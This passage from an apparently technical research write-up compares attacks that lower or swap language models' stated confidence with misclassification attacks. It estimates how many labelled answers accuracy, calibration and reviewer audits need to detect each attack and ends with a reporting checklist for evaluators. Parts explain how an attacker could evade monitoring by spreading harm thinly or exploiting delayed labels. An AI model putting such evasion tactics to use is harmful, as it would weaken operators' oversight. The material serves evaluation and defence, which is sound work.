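The tests of defences have the same weakness. A filter that removes unusual words left a success rate of 98% on Mistral-7B, but that rate doesn't show how large the remaining effect was, or whether the filter could have warned an operator that someone had altered the text. On medical questions, the success rate for the same model was 57.2%, not far above the 50% that random changes in entropy, one of the two measures, would produce.

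### Attacks on stated confidence

The attacks of Obadinma and Zhu lower a language model's stated confidence by altering the text it receives. If $C(\tilde{x})$ is the confidence the model states after reading the altered text, their attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ C(\tilde{x})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{Sim}(x,\tilde{x})>\tau,$$

where $\text{Sim}$ measures how similar the altered text is to the original and $\tau$ is the minimum similarity. Unlike a confidence attack, this has no condition on the answer. The researchers count changed answers as a further success of the attack.

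The main test covered Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on general, medical and yes-or-no questions, with four ways of asking for confidence. A smaller test covered two larger models. Some attacks replace words with synonyms, some also swap or remove words, and some introduce typos. The results are averages for altered questions, and the fall in confidence is measured on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Type of change | Fall in stated confidence | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
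|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 5.8 | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms, swaps and removals | 7.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Synonyms, swaps and removals | 4.7 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | Synonyms, swaps and removals | 4.8 | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Words and typos | 4.2 | 13.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o | Words and typos | 6.6 | 25.0% | 58.4% |

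These attacks are therefore poor evidence that attacks on confidence are hard to notice. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 four-option questions right, and an attack changes answers at the rates in the second row. It turns 294 right answers into wrong ones and changes 222 wrong answers. If a third of those 222 become right, accuracy falls by 22 percentage points, which an ordinary accuracy monitor would detect once the correct answers were available.

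Many of the changed answers may have little to do with confidence. On Llama-3-8B, adding random words to the model's instructions changed 45% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones, but lowered average confidence by only 0.3 points. Words chosen to lower confidence reduced it by 10.3 points and changed 56% of right answers and 62% of wrong ones. A more natural-sounding version changed only 7% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones, but lowered confidence by just 3.4 points. An attack that keeps the answers the same may therefore lose much of its effect on confidence, but the wording also differed, so this comparison can't establish that.

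To find out, an evaluator could repeat the experiment and reject every text change that alters the model's answer. The attacker would probably have less freedom than with images, because an attacker can change a pixel's brightness very slightly but can only keep or replace a word, much like adding or removing a link in a graph.

For comparison, Obadinma and Zhu gave the models text from a benchmark of ordinary adversarial attacks, which aim to produce wrong answers. These attacks reduced accuracy but lowered stated confidence by 5% at most. An operator who monitored only stated confidence would probably miss them.

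It's also unclear whether people would notice the altered text. Typos and missing words are visible, but many genuine questions contain them too, and a reader who never saw the original may not find them suspicious. A high similarity score doesn't show that a change would go unnoticed, because a sentence can keep its meaning and still read oddly. Changes to the operator's instructions are much easier to catch, since the operator can compare them with a stored copy. In the word-level test, attacks on the instructions lowered confidence more than attacks on the question did, so an attacker may have to choose between a stronger attack and a less noticeable one.

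Obadinma and Zhu report that common defences were mostly ineffective or made things worse. A defence can fail to restore the original confidence even when the altered text is easy to detect, so an evaluator should measure detection separately, using both readers and filters. The test should include genuine questions with typos and awkward wording, because a filter that flags all of them would be of little use.

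### Frontier models

No one appears to have published a test of an answer-preserving confidence attack on a frontier model released in 2026. GPT-4o, the most capable model in the studies above, came out in 2024, and the attacks on it didn't hold the answer fixed.

The results on small open models may not carry over to frontier models. Outsiders who test a closed model usually have to rely on its stated confidence or the agreement between its answers, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues left both signals out of their main results. With Gemma on GQA, these signals had AUROCs of only about 0.55 before any attack, so an attacker had little useful information to remove. A frontier model's stated confidence may well be more informative, and an attack could therefore do more damage. Developers have internal access to their own models, so they could run the strict image test and publish the results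 without releasing the attack.

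## Comparing the two kinds of attack at equal harm

To tell which kind of attack is harder to notice, an evaluator has to compare them at equal harm, because any attack becomes harder to notice if the attacker does less with it. A confidence attack that lets two extra errors past a gate is probably harder to notice than a misclassification attack that lets through two hundred, even if confidence attacks are no stealthier in general. The published studies don't include an equal-harm comparison. Neither Galil and El-Yaniv nor Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran misclassification attacks. Obadinma and colleagues ran both kinds against the same detectors but didn't match them for harm.

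The evaluator also has to specify what the operator monitors, because an operator who tracks both accuracy and calibration can notice attacks that Emde and colleagues say go unnoticed when the operator tracks only accuracy.

### Two attacks that let the same errors through

In the earlier example, the gate accepts 800 of 1,000 answers, 80 of them wrong, and defers the other 200, 120 of them wrong. The exchange attack swaps the confidence of those 120 deferred wrong answers with that of 120 accepted right ones. A misclassification attack can do the same harm by making 120 accepted right answers wrong while leaving their confidence at 0.9.

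| | No attack | Exchange | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs touched | 0 | 240 | 120 |
| Answers accepted | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 200 | 200 |
| Accepted error | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Share of deferred answers that are right | 40% | 100% | 40% |

If reviewers correct every deferred answer, 200 wrong answers get through under either attack, and the reviewers have the same workload. The harm is therefore equal by both measures.

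The exchange damages calibration twice as much. Both attacks open a gap of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy among the accepted answers, which contributes 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 to ECE. Only the exchange disturbs the deferred answers, which adds another 0.12. An operator who measures calibration would therefore notice the exchange more easily.

Assuming that confidence stays at 0.9 favors the misclassification attacker. If confidence in some of the altered answers fell below the gate's threshold, reviewers would catch them, and the attacker would have to alter more inputs to do the same harm.

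The confidence attacker has other disadvantages. The exchange already gets every wrong answer past the gate, so it can't do any more harm of this kind, while a misclassification attacker could go on altering accepted answers until all 800 were wrong. The exchange also requires knowing which answers are right, and Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this requirement is a weakness of their own attack at large scale. Without that knowledge, the confidence attacker had to touch 400 inputs to reach an accepted error of 22.5%. A misclassification attacker could change accepted answers at random, since 90% of them are right, and would reach 25% after about 138 inputs. (This allows for a few wrong answers becoming right by luck.)

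The number of altered inputs also matters for adversarial-input detectors. The exchange alters twice as many inputs as the other attack, so it sets off fewer alarms only if the detector flags each altered input less than half as often. In the earlier estimates for one detector, this was true in the black-box comparison (31% against 96%) but not in the white-box one (61% against 87%).

### How many labels each check needs

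An operator who audits a random sample of answers wants to know whether the error rate has risen from its usual value $p_0$ to some higher value $p_1$. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the number of labelled answers needed for a one-sided test:

$$N\ge\frac{(a\,s_0+b\,s_1)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2},\qquad s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)} .$$

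The multiplier $a$ depends on the chance of a false alarm, and $b$ on the chance of detecting a real rise (the test's power). Both come from the standard normal distribution. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80%, $a$ is 1.645 and $b$ is 0.842.

The misclassification attack raises the overall error rate from 0.20 to 0.32, so an audit of overall accuracy needs

$$\left(\frac{1.645\times0.400+0.842\times0.466}{0.12}\right)^2\approx 77$$

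labelled answers. No number of labels would reveal the exchange in this audit, because overall accuracy doesn't change.

If the operator samples only accepted answers, the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.25 under either attack, and about 33 labels are enough to detect the increase. Even against the misclassification attack, this audit needs fewer labels than the overall one, because all the new errors are among the accepted answers.

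These figures are slightly optimistic because the formula approximates a count of errors by a normal distribution. An exact calculation gives the accepted-answer audit only 75% power with 33 labels. The handbook's continuity correction adds $1/(p_1-p_0)$ to the sample size, which raises it to 40 labels and increases the exact power to 82%.

Operators may also want to ignore small changes. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the operator chooses in advance. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the overall audit needs about 250 labels and the accepted-answer audit about 91. Their framework also lets the operator choose the performance measure, so a hospital could test accuracy among accepted answers.

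An operator who has already collected 77 labels for an overall audit needs no more to detect the exchange. About 62 of the labels will belong to accepted answers and 15 to deferred ones, and comparing each group's error rate with its usual value would reveal the attack. The operator would miss it only by combining the groups into a single accuracy figure.

### What reviewers of deferred answers would notice

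After the exchange, reviewers find that every deferred answer is right, instead of the usual 40%. On clean data, the chance that four deferred answers in a row are right is $0.4^4\approx 2.6\%$, and the chance for six is 0.4%, so four cases are enough for a test at the 5% level.

The reviewers would never notice the misclassification attack because it doesn't affect the deferred answers, while the overall accuracy audit doesn't detect the exchange.

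A reviewer who watches continuously needs a stricter rule than one who tests once. In a batch of 200 deferred answers on the clean system, a run of at least four right answers occurs by chance about three times. A run of at least six occurs about once in every two batches, and a run of at least ten about once in 80. A run of ten would therefore make a reasonable alarm.

The order of these checks depends on the model. In the gate experiment on InternVL and POPE from the previous section, the attack on token probability reduced the accuracy of accepted answers from 96% to 65% at the model's usual error rate. An auditor who checks eight accepted answers and raises an alarm if two or more are wrong would detect the attack 83% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Reviewers would have to check about 35 deferred answers to detect it, because most of those were right even before the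 attack. To do roughly the same harm, a misclassification attacker would have to flip about 84 accepted answers per thousand. This would lower overall accuracy from 0.895 to 0.811, a drop that takes about 99 labels to detect.

### Spreading the harm more thinly

All of these checks need much more data if the attacker settles for less harm per attack. Suppose each attack does a tenth of the harm, so that 12 extra errors per thousand answers pass the gate instead of 120. The error rate among accepted answers then rises only from 10% to 11.5%.

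| Check | Attack it can reveal | Labels needed at full harm | Labels needed at a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Misclassification | 77 | about 7,000 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | Both | 33 | about 2,600 |
| Share of deferred answers that are right | Exchange | 4 | about 420 |

The number of labels needed to detect a change grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a tenth of the harm takes up to a hundred times as many labels. The swaps still show most clearly among the deferred answers, because there are only 200 of them. Twelve swaps change the share of right answers by six points there, compared with 1.5 points among the accepted answers.

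A slow attack can do more total damage before anyone detects it. If the system handles 1,000 answers a day and the operator labels 33 of the accepted ones each day, collecting 2,600 labels takes almost 80 days. By then, about 950 extra errors have passed the gate, compared with 120 on the first day of the full attack. This applies to both kinds of attack, so an evaluator should hold the period constant as well as the harm.

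The attacker can lose this advantage by concentrating on one group of people. Dolin and colleagues warn that average performance can hide a decline in a subgroup of patients. If all 12 extra errors affect a group with 40 accepted answers, 4 of which were already wrong, its error rate rises from 10% to 40%. About 13 labels from the group would be enough to detect this, but the operator has to know which group to check.

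At the extreme, a fraudster alters a single case. Making one correct answer wrong lowers accuracy over 1,000 answers from 0.800 to 0.799, while accuracy ordinarily varies by about 0.013 between batches. Raising the confidence of one wrong answer has an equally negligible effect on accepted error and ECE. Neither attack would be detectable in any aggregate measure, so the fraudster has no reason to prefer one kind over the other to avoid accuracy monitoring.

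The choice depends more on what the model would have answered without an attack. If it already gets the fraudster's case wrong with low confidence, raising the confidence is enough. If it gets the case right, only a misclassification attack can get a wrong answer accepted. To catch either attack, the operator has to examine the case itself, for example with an adversarial-input detector or a second model.

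### When labels arrive late or never

As mentioned earlier, an accuracy monitor can't reveal a misclassification attack until labels arrive, and some operators get them late or not at all.

In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study, six machine-learning engineers reported problems caused by delayed labels. One said that feedback on live data was "always delayed by at least 2 weeks". *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* gives typical delays of days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. Confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer, including the time banks take to validate and install a corrected model.

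Some labels never arrive. For example, a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found 15 that report missing or late labels as a problem. The reported problems include labels that exist for only some cases and labels that change because someone acted on the prediction.

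These sources show that the problem exists, but not how common it is. Dolin and colleagues cite a review of AI health tools registered with the US regulator, where only 9% of the tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The rest may have no accuracy monitor, in which case a confidence attack would have none to evade.

Operators without labels often rely on signals that don't need them, but the two attacks can evade those as well. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* tested a combination of such signals on about 590,000 card transactions with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The signals detected every artificial shift that noticeably changed the inputs, but missed shifts that changed only the correct answers and left the inputs looking the same. The misclassification attack in the 1,000-answer example poses a similar problem for anyone monitoring confidence because,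 like the exchange, it leaves the distribution of confidence unchanged.

Even without labels, records of the model's answers could still reveal the misclassification attack. If a lender's model switched 120 answers per thousand from "refuse" to "approve", the approval rate would rise by 12 percentage points that same day. An attacker could avoid this by switching equal numbers in each direction, if both kinds of error served the attacker's purpose. The exchange never changes the approval rate of the model's answers.

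Late labels can make the confidence attack easier to notice than the misclassification attack. Suppose labels arrive after 30 days, but reviewers handle deferred cases the day they come in. The reviewers could notice the confidence attack on the first day, while the misclassification attack would let through 3,600 extra errors before the first label arrived.

This reversal requires reviewers who can tell the right answer immediately. Someone checking whether a photograph shows a stop sign can do this, and could also audit accepted answers without waiting. A loan officer's decision, however, is another prediction, and the outcome is still months away. In lending, both attacks might stay hidden until customers began to default, and an accuracy monitor would give the confidence attacker an advantage only then.

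### What to report

The study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues is a good model for reporting a confidence attack, though it lacks the comparison with a misclassification attack. An evaluator who wants to test the claim of greater stealth should report the following for both kinds of attack:

1. The condition for counting an answer as unchanged, and how many items failed it. The misclassification attack needs the opposite figure, the number of answers that changed.

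2. What the attacker knows. This covers access to the model, to the detector and to the correct answers, with separate results for oracle and label-free attackers.

3. How many inputs the attacker touched, how large the changes were, and over what period. Two attacks with equal harm may differ greatly on all three.

4. The clean baseline at a realistic error rate. Workshop participants in the report by Rao and colleagues asked whether operators had established performance baselines at all. The test set also affects the size of the apparent harm. In the InternVL experiment, accepted accuracy fell from 0.744 to 0.182 on a set where half the answers were wrong, which corresponds to the fall from 96% to 65% at the model's usual error rate. The evaluator should also explain who or what judged the answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used a model as the judge and found that it agreed with people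 on 99.0% of 300 items.

5. The effect of random noise of the same size as the attack. If noise alone moves confidence or changes answers by a similar amount, the attacker has achieved little, and an operator will have trouble telling the attack from ordinary variation.

6. Every threshold, fixed on clean data before the attack. This includes the gate's threshold, the detector's alarm level and the smallest fall in performance that counts as a problem. Rao and colleagues list the setting of baselines and thresholds as a gap in current monitoring, so the evaluator may have to choose values that no operator has yet adopted.

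7. Intervals from resampling the same items. The evaluator repeatedly draws items at random, with replacement, and keeps the clean and attacked result for each item together. In the misclassification example, this gives a fall in accuracy of 12 points, plus or minus about 2. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would almost double the margin. The evaluator should also repeat the attack with different random seeds, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did with three.

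8. A separate result for each observer. For each one, the evaluator should report the false-alarm rate, the number of labels or reviewed cases needed to detect the attack, how long these take to arrive, and how much harm the attack does in the meantime. If an observer could never detect the attack, the evaluator should report that as well.
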